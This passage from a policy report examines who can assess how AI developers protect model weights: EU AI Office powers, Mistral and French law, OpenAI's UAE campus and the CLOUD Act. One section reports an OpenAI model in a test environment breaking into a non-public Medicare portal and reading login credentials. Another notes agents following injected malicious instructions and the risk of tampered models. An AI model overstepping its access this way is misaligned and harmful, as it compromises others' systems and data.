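The dispute has a limited effect on security assessments, because a large developer usually relies on the same staff and login system to protect released and unreleased models. An evaluator who examined the defences around a released model would therefore learn a good deal about those around the others. But a developer that kept its best model on a separate network and used it only internally could argue that the Commission had no authority over it, even though a thief might want that model most. The Code could fill part of this gap. In April the Commission took the view that Anthropic's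 commitments extended to services not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

### ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5

Those April talks were about access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos, which the company had just previewed to selected organisations. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still withholding it for its own. Hans de Vries, a former board member of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, played down the delay, pointing out that companies were already repairing their own software with less sophisticated models.

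In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA. The two sides then negotiated for months over the type and extent of that access, according to the Bloomberg story in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The American export directive in June complicated the talks. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency would not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

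Virkkunen had predicted that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office's powers took effect in August (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). But when ENISA got its access five weeks after they took effect, the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. No public account suggests that the Commission used its power under Article 92, which ENISA does not share. The Commission may have doubted whether Article 92 covered a model available only to approved partners.

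This dispute was about capability testing. ENISA received a model to examine but is not reported to have learned anything about how Anthropic protects the weights. The delay is relevant to security assessments because US controls affected an arrangement that Anthropic itself had proposed. An unnamed EU official admitted to AFP that the same problem could arise again.

### Evidence that could lead to a fine

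A developer that answers the AI Office's questions gives evidence to the body that can punish it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for inadequate security by up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model.

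If testers from NCSC found a copy of the weights on the forgotten backup server described earlier, the developer would need to fix the problem. If the Commission found it, it could also use the discovery as evidence that the developer's security was inadequate. One weakness would not necessarily prove that the developer had broken the law, which requires adequate rather than perfect protection. But the company's lawyers would probably want to check every answer before an engineer gave it. They might also discourage frank internal tests, because the Commission could later demand the reports.

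The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. EU competition law gives companies a limited right not to admit an infringement, but they must still hand over existing documents. The courts would probably take a similar approach to the AI Act.

Developers might also worry about who else could read the material. If the Commission opened a case against one developer and relied on a competitor's documents, that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts could be allowed to see them. They would have to keep the documents confidential, and the Commission can withhold material in exceptional cases. A company that supplied its documents voluntarily is treated as having agreed to this access, so cooperating early doesn't prevent it.

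The regulation generally requires companies to send documents to the Commission electronically. In July, Eunews (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying that "the Commission is a target for cyberattacks". The Commission could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's own systems, since it can set the technical conditions of access.

By Virkkunen's account, the companies answered the August requests despite this. So far, fear of penalties explains guarded answers better than it explains outright refusal. Refusing can itself lead to a fine, so the Commission can put pressure on reluctant companies in a way that AISI cannot.

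### Published powers or private arrangements

The EU's system has the advantage that companies can read the rules in advance. A request for access to a model must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to comment on the preliminary findings, and the company can challenge the decision in court. Washington's informal request in September about British testing had none of these safeguards.

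Published powers also make it easier to treat companies alike. The same duties apply to American, Chinese and European developers, such as Mistral, and no company can escape them by negotiating better terms. Under voluntary arrangements, a cooperative developer may reveal weaknesses that a less cooperative competitor hides.

The Commission has been much less open about how it uses these powers. It did not publish the security questions or the full list of recipients, and Regnier declined to tell AFP what information companies had provided. Some secrecy is necessary, but the Commission could publish the questions without revealing anyone's defences. Outsiders could then see whether it was asking about state attackers or only about ordinary criminals.

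Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). Companies can update such standards faster than the EU can amend a law. But they would also help decide how much security is enough, even though better security costs them money.

The Commission's legal powers only matter if it is willing to use them. After the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that the EU would face serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Commission to use its powers early and to focus on the few developers with the most capable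 models.

The EU also can't override American law. If Washington issued another directive like the one in June, the developer might withdraw its model from Europe, and the EU would then have a weaker claim to inspect anything.

### Could the Commission imitate a state attacker?

The AI Office is small for the number of companies it supervises. AFP put its staff at about 125, while Pisonero Hernández had earlier reported about 140, including 40 working on AI safety. The Commission announced 38 more posts at the end of July. Benifei told AFP that the office needed more resources and technical staff, and Virkkunen has said that evaluating advanced models is becoming harder and requires great expertise.

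etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself. The Commission also plans an EU evaluation capacity that will cover cybersecurity and should start work in 2027, according to its press release. The stated purpose is to strengthen outside assessment of AI capabilities, so this would not by itself give the AI Office people who can test a company's network.

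The EU has no equivalent of the NSA or GCHQ, and most Europeans who know how intelligence agencies attack work for national governments. The Commission can appoint outside experts, and its independence rules mainly concern experts' links to AI developers, so former intelligence officers would not be automatically excluded. The experts must protect what they see, but the regulation doesn't require them to hold a security clearance. A foreign agency might share secret information about attackers only with people who hold a clearance.

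With suitable experts, the Commission could probably check the measures in the Code, such as access controls and protection against insiders. These checks would be valuable because many thefts require no more than a stolen password. A test at RAND's SL4, which assumes the attacker is a capable state, would probably require help from a member state's intelligence service. An American developer would then be opening its network to a country such as France or Germany as well as to the Commission, and the United States would have reason to object.

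## Mistral, a French developer with foreign investors

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. France is its home state, and its headquarters and main data centres are there, so a security assessment of Mistral should be simpler to arrange than one of Google DeepMind. But foreign investors own a large part of Mistral, its customers and partners run its models on servers it does not control, and it gives away the weights of its flagship model.

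### Owners, data centres and military work

No outside investor controls the company, according to published figures. Each founder held at least 8% in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025). ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, paid €1.3 billion for 11% that year. In May 2026 a French parliamentary inquiry asked Mensch whether Americans could buy Mistral. He answered under oath that venture capital firms held less than 30%, that he had turned to American firms for lack of European ones, and that the company intended to stay independent (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

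In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so investors in the round bought at most about 14% of the company. Samsung Electronics led the round with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists as investors Nvidia, funds managed by BlackRock, the state of Luxembourg, and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. It does not give the size of each stake.

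Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was training its new generation of models in France. He also mentioned a 25-megawatt site in Sweden and plans for an 80-megawatt one in France in 2027. Customers can use the models on Mistral's servers or have Mistral install them on their own. Fortune (2025) reported that by January 2025 the company had distribution deals with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and offices in Britain, California and Singapore.

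In January 2026 France's Ministry of the Armed Forces announced a framework agreement that lets all the services use Mistral's models on infrastructure France controls. Mensch said that Mistral also works with France's allies and that it claims no say over how the ministry uses its products.

### Investors, servers and chips

A minority stake does not entitle the investor's state to assess a developer's security. The Dutch government cannot send inspectors into a French data centre on the grounds that ASML, a Dutch company, owns about a tenth of Mistral. ASML also gained a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, but it describes the role as advisory. An investor could make its funding conditional on a security audit, but the audit would be private, and the investor's government would have no right to see the results.

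The location of Mistral's servers matters more than who owns its shares. Sweden is a host state and has authority over the site there, while Britain and the United States can each apply their law to staff and equipment in Mistral's local offices. The Cloud Act of 2018 also lets US investigators demand data from a provider under American jurisdiction, even if the provider keeps the data abroad. If an American cloud company ran an unpublished Mistral model, investigators might be able to demand the weights. Mistral's Californian office might also be enough for an American court to claim jurisdiction over the company. But the Act is for obtaining evidence in criminal cases and does not authorise anyone to test a company's defences.

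In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing capacity. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft's cloud customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's French data centres. Microsoft is the tenant, so the deal gives Washington no territorial claim to assess Mistral. But an assessor will have more to check, because attackers might try to reach Mistral's systems through a tenant's.

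The US government's strongest leverage over Mistral is probably the supply of chips. Mistral trains its models on Nvidia processors, and the government could attach security conditions, perhaps including inspections, to future exports of them. Mistral could refuse these conditions if it could do without the chips, just as it could refuse a market state's conditions if it could do without that market.

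### ANSSI and INESIA

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, reports to the prime minister through the government's defence and security secretariat, while the foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, belongs to the armed forces ministry. ANSSI therefore avoids the conflict between defending and spying that the NCSC faces as part of GCHQ. The separation is incomplete, because ANSSI works with the DGSE, the domestic intelligence service and the military's cyber command when France responds to serious attacks. A developer would still want written limits on what ANSSI may pass on to others.

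ANSSI can require security checks on the most important systems of companies that France designates as vital to the nation. The government keeps the list of those companies secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral is on it.

France created INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI, in January 2025. It has no separate legal status or powers of its own, and coordinates the work of ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government team that studies digital platforms. It mainly evaluates models, so it is closer to Britain's AISI than to NCSC. In 2025 French evaluators joined a Singapore-led exercise that tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages. One of the models was Mistral Large, a predecessor of Mistral's current flagship. The exercise did not examine the company's own defences.

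A search of news coverage found no report that either body has assessed how well Mistral protects its weights. ANSSI could have done so privately, particularly before the armed forces adopted the models. The closest public equivalent is an application for ANSSI's cloud label.

### What the SecNumCloud label covers

SecNumCloud is ANSSI's security label for cloud services. It has 263 requirements and about 1,200 checkpoints, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud, premier bilan 10 ans après la sortie du référentiel*. An independent evaluator audits the service under ANSSI's authority, and ANSSI decides whether to grant the label. The process takes two to three years, including preparation. The label then lasts three years, and auditors re-examine a third of the service each year.

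Since 2022 the rules have also limited foreign control, mainly to keep data out of reach of laws such as the Cloud Act. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. No owner based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the shares or votes, and all such owners together may hold no more than 39%. The provider must also be able to keep the service running without a foreign supplier.

Mistral could be close to the 39% limit if it applied for its own cloud. The September round would have diluted the American funds' stake from just under 30% in May to about 26%. If investors from outside the EU had bought all of the new 14%, their combined stake with the American funds would be about 40%. European investors bought part of the round, which lowers that figure, but earlier holdings by companies such as Nvidia could raise it, because the 30% Mensch cited covered only venture capital firms.

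Numspot, a cloud company with only French owners, does not have that problem. *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle* (Boero, 2026) reports that the two companies announced an AI service for public bodies and regulated industries in September 2026 and are seeking the label for it. They have a commercial reason to do so. According to OVHcloud's *SNC Cloud Platform obtient la qualification SecNumCloud, disponibilité générale pour notre clientèle*, a French decree of April 2026 requires certified cloud services for the state's sensitive data.

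The Numspot audit would cover much of what a security assessment needs, including staff, premises and network controls, but only for that service. It would not have to include the clusters where Mistral trains new models or its researchers' laptops. Two or three years is also long compared with the three weeks Mistral took to release Large 4's weights after previewing the model.

The foreign-control rules allow foreign technology. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, obtained the label in 2025 for a service built on Google's cloud software. By contrast, the "sovereign" service that Microsoft and Mistral advertised in July does not meet the French definition, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*. The label therefore depends more on who runs the service than on who wrote the software. Negotiations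 on an equivalent EU label failed in 2024 because a group of countries led by Germany opposed the French rules on sovereignty.

### What the blocking statute forbids

If Britain or the United States wanted to assess Mistral, the company would have to consider a 1968 French law, usually called the blocking statute. France passed it to protect French shipping companies from American antitrust demands and widened it in 1980 to cover business generally. It contains two prohibitions relevant to such an assessment.

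The first bars French citizens and residents, and the managers and staff of companies established in France, from giving a foreign public authority economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security, essential economic interests or public order. It applies in any country, and to speech as well as documents. A Mistral engineer who described the company's network to NCSC staff in London could break the law, even if Mistral had agreed to the assessment.

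The second forbids anyone to request or provide such information as evidence for foreign court or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. This would matter if an American regulator investigated Mistral and demanded its penetration-test reports. Both offences carry up to six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company.

A 2022 decree requires a company that receives a foreign request to report it to SISSE, the economy ministry's economic security service. SISSE then has a month to give its opinion on whether the statute applies. Before a voluntary assessment, Mistral could use this procedure to find out what it may disclose. It could probably share a summary of its security policies, but probably not a list of its unrepaired weaknesses, because it supplies the French armed forces.

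The statute offers less protection against a foreign court. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held in the *Aérospatiale* case that the statute did not prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. American judges weigh the risk that a company will be punished in France for complying, but only one conviction is publicly known, a €10,000 fine that France's highest court upheld in 2007. A French company can therefore face a greater risk of being penalised in the US for refusing an order than in France for obeying it.

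The statute also has a gap for private testers. Mistral could hire a British security firm without giving anything to a foreign authority, but section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act would still let the firm pass its findings to GCHQ. The statute would not help Mistral refuse a lawful request from the European Commission either, because the AI Act is law in France.

### What publishing Large 4 changed

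Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and put its weights on the download site Hugging Face on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres (Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*). The licence lets users run and modify the model, but companies need a separate agreement to sell access to it.

A thief who copied the weights in mid-October would have had them about two weeks before the public did. Now that anyone can download them, all Mistral can still lose to theft of that model is licence fees. Foreign governments can also test the model without asking Mistral or France, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, after running the downloaded weights on its own servers. It found that agents built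 on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI later tested a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI.

CAISI is part of a department that promotes American technology, so it isn't a neutral judge of foreign competitors. But if it tested Large 4, French evaluators or anyone else who doubted the results could download the same weights and repeat the tests. They couldn't do that with a closed American model without the developer's cooperation.

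Open weights also let testers examine a model without its safeguards, whereas with a closed model they would need the developer to switch them off. Mistral claims that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests related to cyberattacks, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. People who have the weights can retrain the model to remove those refusals, so testers should measure what it can do without them.

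By August 2026 the US government was reportedly planning to review only closed models before their release. Mistral would then not have to give Washington early access to an open model like Large 4, and CAISI could test it only once attackers had it too. The exemption has some logic, since a review just before publication doesn't help keep the weights secret. But a review might still show that the model is too dangerous to publish, and nobody can undo publication afterwards.

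All this concerns capability testing. A security assessment of Mistral is still useful because publication removes only one of the things worth stealing.

| What Mistral holds | Harm if stolen | Harm if altered | Can outsiders examine it without consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights of Large 4 | Very little | Later downloads could contain a hidden flaw | Yes |
| Unreleased and restricted models | The thief gets a model others lack | Partners could rely on a sabotaged model | No |
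| Customer data | Exposes companies and public bodies | Customers could receive wrong answers | No |
| Training and publishing systems | Reveals methods and know-how | An attacker could tamper with every later model | No |

Mistral already restricts a version of Large 4 specialised for cybersecurity work to selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Each copy outside Mistral's network is another target. Mensch said that an employee of an early customer was responsible for the January 2024 leak that RAND counted. An assessor who tested only Mistral's own servers would have missed that risk.

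Tampering is in one respect a bigger danger for an open developer. If an attacker secretly altered a model before its release, users would install it on thousands of machines that Mistral could not update. A digital signature can prove that a downloaded file is the one Mistral published, but it cannot rule out interference during training. Assessors would therefore have to check who can change the training data, the code and the final file. They should include AI agents in that check, because Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's engineers now instruct agents to write code instead of writing it themselves.

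### French, European and allied assessors

ANSSI is the obvious body to lead an assessment. It can work in Mistral's offices and main data centres under French law, and its officials can hold the clearances needed to discuss military work. The blocking statute doesn't apply to a French agency.

The objection is that the French state is also Mistral's customer, shareholder and champion. Mensch estimated that French public orders account for about 10% of software revenue. Cédric O, a former minister under President Macron, was an early adviser to the company and a major shareholder, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). Politicians also want to keep the company French. When reports suggested that Apple might buy Mistral, the MP Sophia Chikirou asked the government about the threat to French sovereignty (*Préserver Mistral AI*).

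Some of these interests favour a strict assessment. An army that depends on Mistral's models has strong reasons to find out whether a foreign spy could alter them. France is more likely to withhold information about weaknesses than to avoid looking for them, because a bad report could reduce Mistral's foreign sales. Mistral earns about 70% of its revenue outside France, so many foreign customers would rely on an assessor with a reason to reassure them. ANSSI could reduce this problem by using independent evaluators and published criteria, as it does for SecNumCloud, and by inviting Germany's cybersecurity agency to observe.

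The European Commission is further from the company but still has an interest in it. The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* lists the Commission among the backers of the Scaleup Europe Fund. The investment firm EQT manages the fund, so Commission officials don't necessarily choose its investments. Even so, an American developer fined by the AI Office for poor security could point out that the EU had money in a competitor.

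The Commission's powers over Large 4 are also uncertain. The AI Act's security duties apply if the model poses systemic risk, and the model's open licence would not exempt it. According to news.at, Mistral does not state in its documents how the model is classified. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. As a rough guide, 3,800 Nvidia processors from the 2022 generation, running at 40% of their rated speed, would reach that threshold in about eleven weeks. Mistral may well have passed the threshold, but it has not published the length of the training run or the chips' speed.

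Voluntary scrutiny has not worked well so far. AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that Mistral did not answer a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign and research group, and came last of nine companies in the institute's ranking of AI risk management. Mistral replied that the method penalises open models, whose customers are left to build their own safeguards. That objection is fair for parts of such a ranking, but it would not justify weak protection of customer data or unreleased models.

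British or American assessors would be harder to accuse of favouring a French champion, but their countries have their own AI interests. The reported British operation against Belgacom also gives a European company reason for caution. Mensch told the inquiry that it was unthinkable to let Anthropic's Mythos scan the French army's code. A government that agreed with him would be unlikely to let a foreign agency map the network of the company that supplies the army's AI.

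Allies could still help without seeing that map, by telling ANSSI which groups were targeting Mistral and how they usually broke in.

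## American developers' offices and data centres abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in several countries, and many of their foreign customers use models that run on servers outside the United States. What a host state could learn from inspecting one of these sites depends on whether the people or machines there can access the model weights.

### Sales offices, research offices and data centres

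Anthropic opened an office in Tokyo in October 2025, mainly to serve Japanese customers. Sales staff need customer records and the same models that customers buy, so they have no obvious need for access to model weights, but researchers often do. OpenAI has researchers in London, and Anthropic has researchers in London and Zurich. Their accounts may give them access to code or unreleased models, as at Google DeepMind's London office. Neither company publishes a list of what staff at each office can access.

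A data centre that runs a model has to hold a copy of the weights, because the chips load them to answer each question. A cloud company often keeps that copy. Amazon rents out Claude and other models through its Bedrock service. According to its documentation, Amazon holds the developers' models in separate accounts in each region, which the developers cannot enter. A German agency that wanted to examine a copy of Claude in Frankfurt would need Amazon's cooperation as well as Anthropic's.

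| Site | What the host could usefully inspect | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales office | Customer records, laptops, and whether a salesperson's account can open code or weights | How the company protects its weights elsewhere |
| Research office | Staff vetting, visitors, and how far a researcher's account reaches | The American servers behind that account |
| Data centre with weights | Guards, cabling, repairs, disposal of old drives, and who can log in remotely | Encryption keys and software that the developer manages from the United States |

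Testing whether salespeople's accounts can open the model weights takes little work and could change the whole assessment. If careless permissions let one of these accounts open them, a spy could get the weights through the sales office as easily as through the research office.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building very large data centres, and its first foreign site is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Emirati technology company G42 builds the one-gigawatt cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Cisco supplies security technology. The cluster will occupy part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42 will probably own the chips that OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026).

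The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This gives the host state an unusually direct conflict of interest, because an Emirati inspector would be checking a site built by the adviser's company, and the adviser might also want to know what is on the servers.

OpenAI has reasons not to offend its host. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes new agreements to supply AI to Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies. Funds in the region are also reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI.

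The site was not yet operating as of the latest public record, on 18 November 2026, when Epoch AI still listed it as under construction. In August an executive at Khazna, which is constructing the buildings, told Khaleej Times that the company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and would hand over capacity before the end of the year (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

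During the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and six people told Reuters that the Emirati government was reconsidering how and where to build the campus. A strike could put model weights at risk, because guards might have to evacuate and damaged drives could leave the site with the rubble. If the UAE spread the campus over more locations, assessors would also have more doors and cables to check. Ideally, they would start before OpenAI copies any weights there, while they can trace the cables without interrupting a service.

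### The security conditions Washington attached

In October 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres. Under this programme, Commerce approves foreign customers in advance so that suppliers don't need a separate licence for every shipment. Data centres that applied had to describe their physical and digital security, owners and customers, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Commerce could also ask the host government for assurances. The programme was mainly meant to stop advanced chips from reaching China, but an on-site review would have let American officials see some of the defences around any model weights stored there.

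In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, with exceptions for close allies. Copying such weights to a server in Abu Dhabi would have counted as an export. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement, but in July 2026 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that there would not be one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

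The US government instead negotiated terms with the UAE. In May 2025 the two governments agreed that the campus would meet "robust US security standards" and that a joint working group would monitor progress, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. In November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department's export control bureau would monitor, but did not list them. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, called the requirements a vague mandate and urged the department to publish them.

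*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, allows OpenAI, Oracle and six other American companies to receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. G42 and its cloud company Core42 can do so until 6 April 2027. They will then have to apply for approval unless they have "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule does not define. If G42 became American, the United States would be the home state of the campus's builder as well as its operators, but the UAE would still have authority over the land.

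The July rule sets no security conditions for the data centres that receive the chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that weights in the Gulf may now be harder to protect, because the US government has less visibility and legal authority there. The criticism is fair, although the November conditions may still apply to chips that G42 received under its licence. Commerce can also issue orders to a single developer, as it did with its June directive on foreign nationals. But no published American rule appears to specify how well OpenAI must protect a copy of its weights in Abu Dhabi.

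### Who verifies the campus's security

G42 has developed physical and digital controls, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, for sites that use American chips. Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, promised that the controls would involve regular audits, checks by third parties and oversight by both governments, but he did not name the auditors. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, G42 is following American standards such as NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls for US government systems. The catalogue contains more than a thousand controls and sets low, moderate and high baselines, so outsiders would need to know which baseline G42 chose.

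Both governments consider the environment a "gold-standard framework", according to a State Department release that The National (2026) quoted in April. Because both also want the campus to succeed, their praise is weaker evidence than a published audit would be. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that in April the State Department was still promising the UAE chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The July rule does not specify how G42 should demonstrate this compliance.

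G42 is also testing a monitoring system that would show its American partners, in real time, who is using the chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes how the system cryptographically tracks each job on the cluster, and quotes a State Department official who called the system voluntary. The system could reveal that a Chinese company was secretly renting the chips, but it might not reveal a theft of model weights, because a thief could copy them from a storage drive without running anything on the cluster.

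The US Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities to stop sensitive American goods from reaching prohibited buyers. The officer could check whether a shipment of chips had arrived and stayed where it should. But finding a hidden route from a contractor's laptop to OpenAI's model weights needs a team of experienced testers.

Several bodies are publicly known to check how G42 uses its chips, but none is publicly known to have tested whether someone could steal model weights from the campus. OpenAI may have arranged such a test privately or may be waiting until the site opens.

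### Permission to enter and keys to decrypt

American inspectors need the UAE's permission to work there, even if OpenAI invites them. The UAE has allowed something similar at Abu Dhabi's airport, where US customs officers inspect travellers and apply American law before flights leave for the United States. A comparable agreement for data centres would have to let inspectors arrive at short notice, since staff with weeks to prepare can hide a lot. It would also have to let inspectors take evidence home without giving the UAE a record of every weakness they find.

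The Emirati authorities can enter the building under their own law, but they might learn little about the model. OpenAI could store the weights there in encrypted form, keep the keys in the United States, and release them only to chips verified to be running approved software, an approach it publicly advocated in 2024. Inspectors would then see locked racks and encrypted drives. OpenAI and Nvidia could also refuse to show them how the system works, to protect trade secrets.

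Encryption makes theft harder, but the building still needs to be inspected. Suppose a maintenance worker attached a device to one of the servers. Emirati police could search the racks, question the worker and find out who had paid him. Without OpenAI's logs, they probably couldn't tell what the device had copied. Engineers in California might see a suspicious connection in those logs but have no way to tell which of two hundred contractors was responsible.

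The UAE may want to examine the American side of the connection too. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's cybersecurity chief, wants data centres secured as "sovereign assets", with protection extending to "every vendor with remote access", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). In Abu Dhabi those vendors would include OpenAI and Oracle. That demand is reasonable because an attacker could enter through the operators' accounts. But to test those accounts properly, Emirati officials would have to access networks in the United States, and they would need permission in turn.

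### What the CLOUD Act reaches

American investigators can obtain some records from a foreign data centre without going there. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give them a customer's emails that it stored in Dublin. The dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. The Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. This can include a foreign subsidiary's data if the American parent has the power to obtain it.

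Under the CLOUD Act, Oracle would probably have to hand over customer data that it controlled in Abu Dhabi. G42's visitor lists and camera recordings would be harder to get, because G42 keeps them and is not an American company. Investigators who wanted OpenAI's own records might use an ordinary subpoena instead, since the CLOUD Act was written for companies that hold other people's data.

Investigators need a warrant or another legal order, and they receive only copies of existing data. The Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data it has no key for.

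It also allows the United States to make agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to American providers. Britain and Australia both have one. Foreign police can't use these agreements to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States, so the agreements are little help when the developer itself is under investigation.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

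Australia had reason to investigate an American developer in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation environment was looking for figures on public spending on medicines for skin diseases in Victoria. When it had trouble finding them, it broke into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the model ran commands, read internal files and login credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records.

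OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without that email.

Australia's claim to investigate rested on the harm. Nobody has reported that the model was running in Australia, and OpenAI had not released it, so a claim as a host or market state would have been weak. The incident was a failure of containment rather than a theft of weights, but Australia would be in a similar position if someone stole an American model and used it against Australian hospitals. It would want to know how the thief got in, and most of the evidence would be in the United States.

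Australian law could compel only part of an answer. Parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and documents, and Parliament can imprison people for contempt, but it can't enforce a summons against someone who stays in California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, and Kwon came in his place. A review board that Parliament created in 2024 can demand documents from companies involved in serious cyber incidents, but it would also struggle to enforce a demand abroad.

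Australia's computer crime laws apply to acts abroad that have results in Australia, but prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult when an AI agent chose the method. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Police would probably have to ask the US Justice Department for help to obtain OpenAI's internal records. None of these powers would let Australian officials test OpenAI's network in the United States.

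OpenAI volunteered more than Australia could easily have forced it to give. Kwon flew to Sydney, apologised and explained why the company had delayed. He promised that it would notify victims at once, even with incomplete information, and described new alarms for models that use the internet in ways they shouldn't. The company had reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI also planned a task force in Australia and was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025.

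OpenAI says that review covers around 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. An Australian agency could hardly repeat it, even with a full copy of the records. The agency could choose a sample and check whether OpenAI had described those cases accurately, but press accounts of the hearing mention no such offer.

The Australian government is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related cyber incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure. Such a law could prevent another delay like the one between August and September, and Australia could enforce it by fining a developer's local business. But companies can report only the incidents they detect, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice this one.

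## Huawei's code in Britain and American code in Russia

Two governments have examined a foreign company's technology far more closely than Australia could examine OpenAI's. Britain has spent more than a decade looking for flaws in equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer. Russia has read the code of American software before letting Russian agencies buy it. In both cases the inspectors were checking a product that organisations in their own country would use, not how well the company protected its own network. But they needed access to a foreign company's secrets and had to decide what to do with the flaws they found, as assessors of an AI developer would.

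### A Huawei laboratory under GCHQ's supervision

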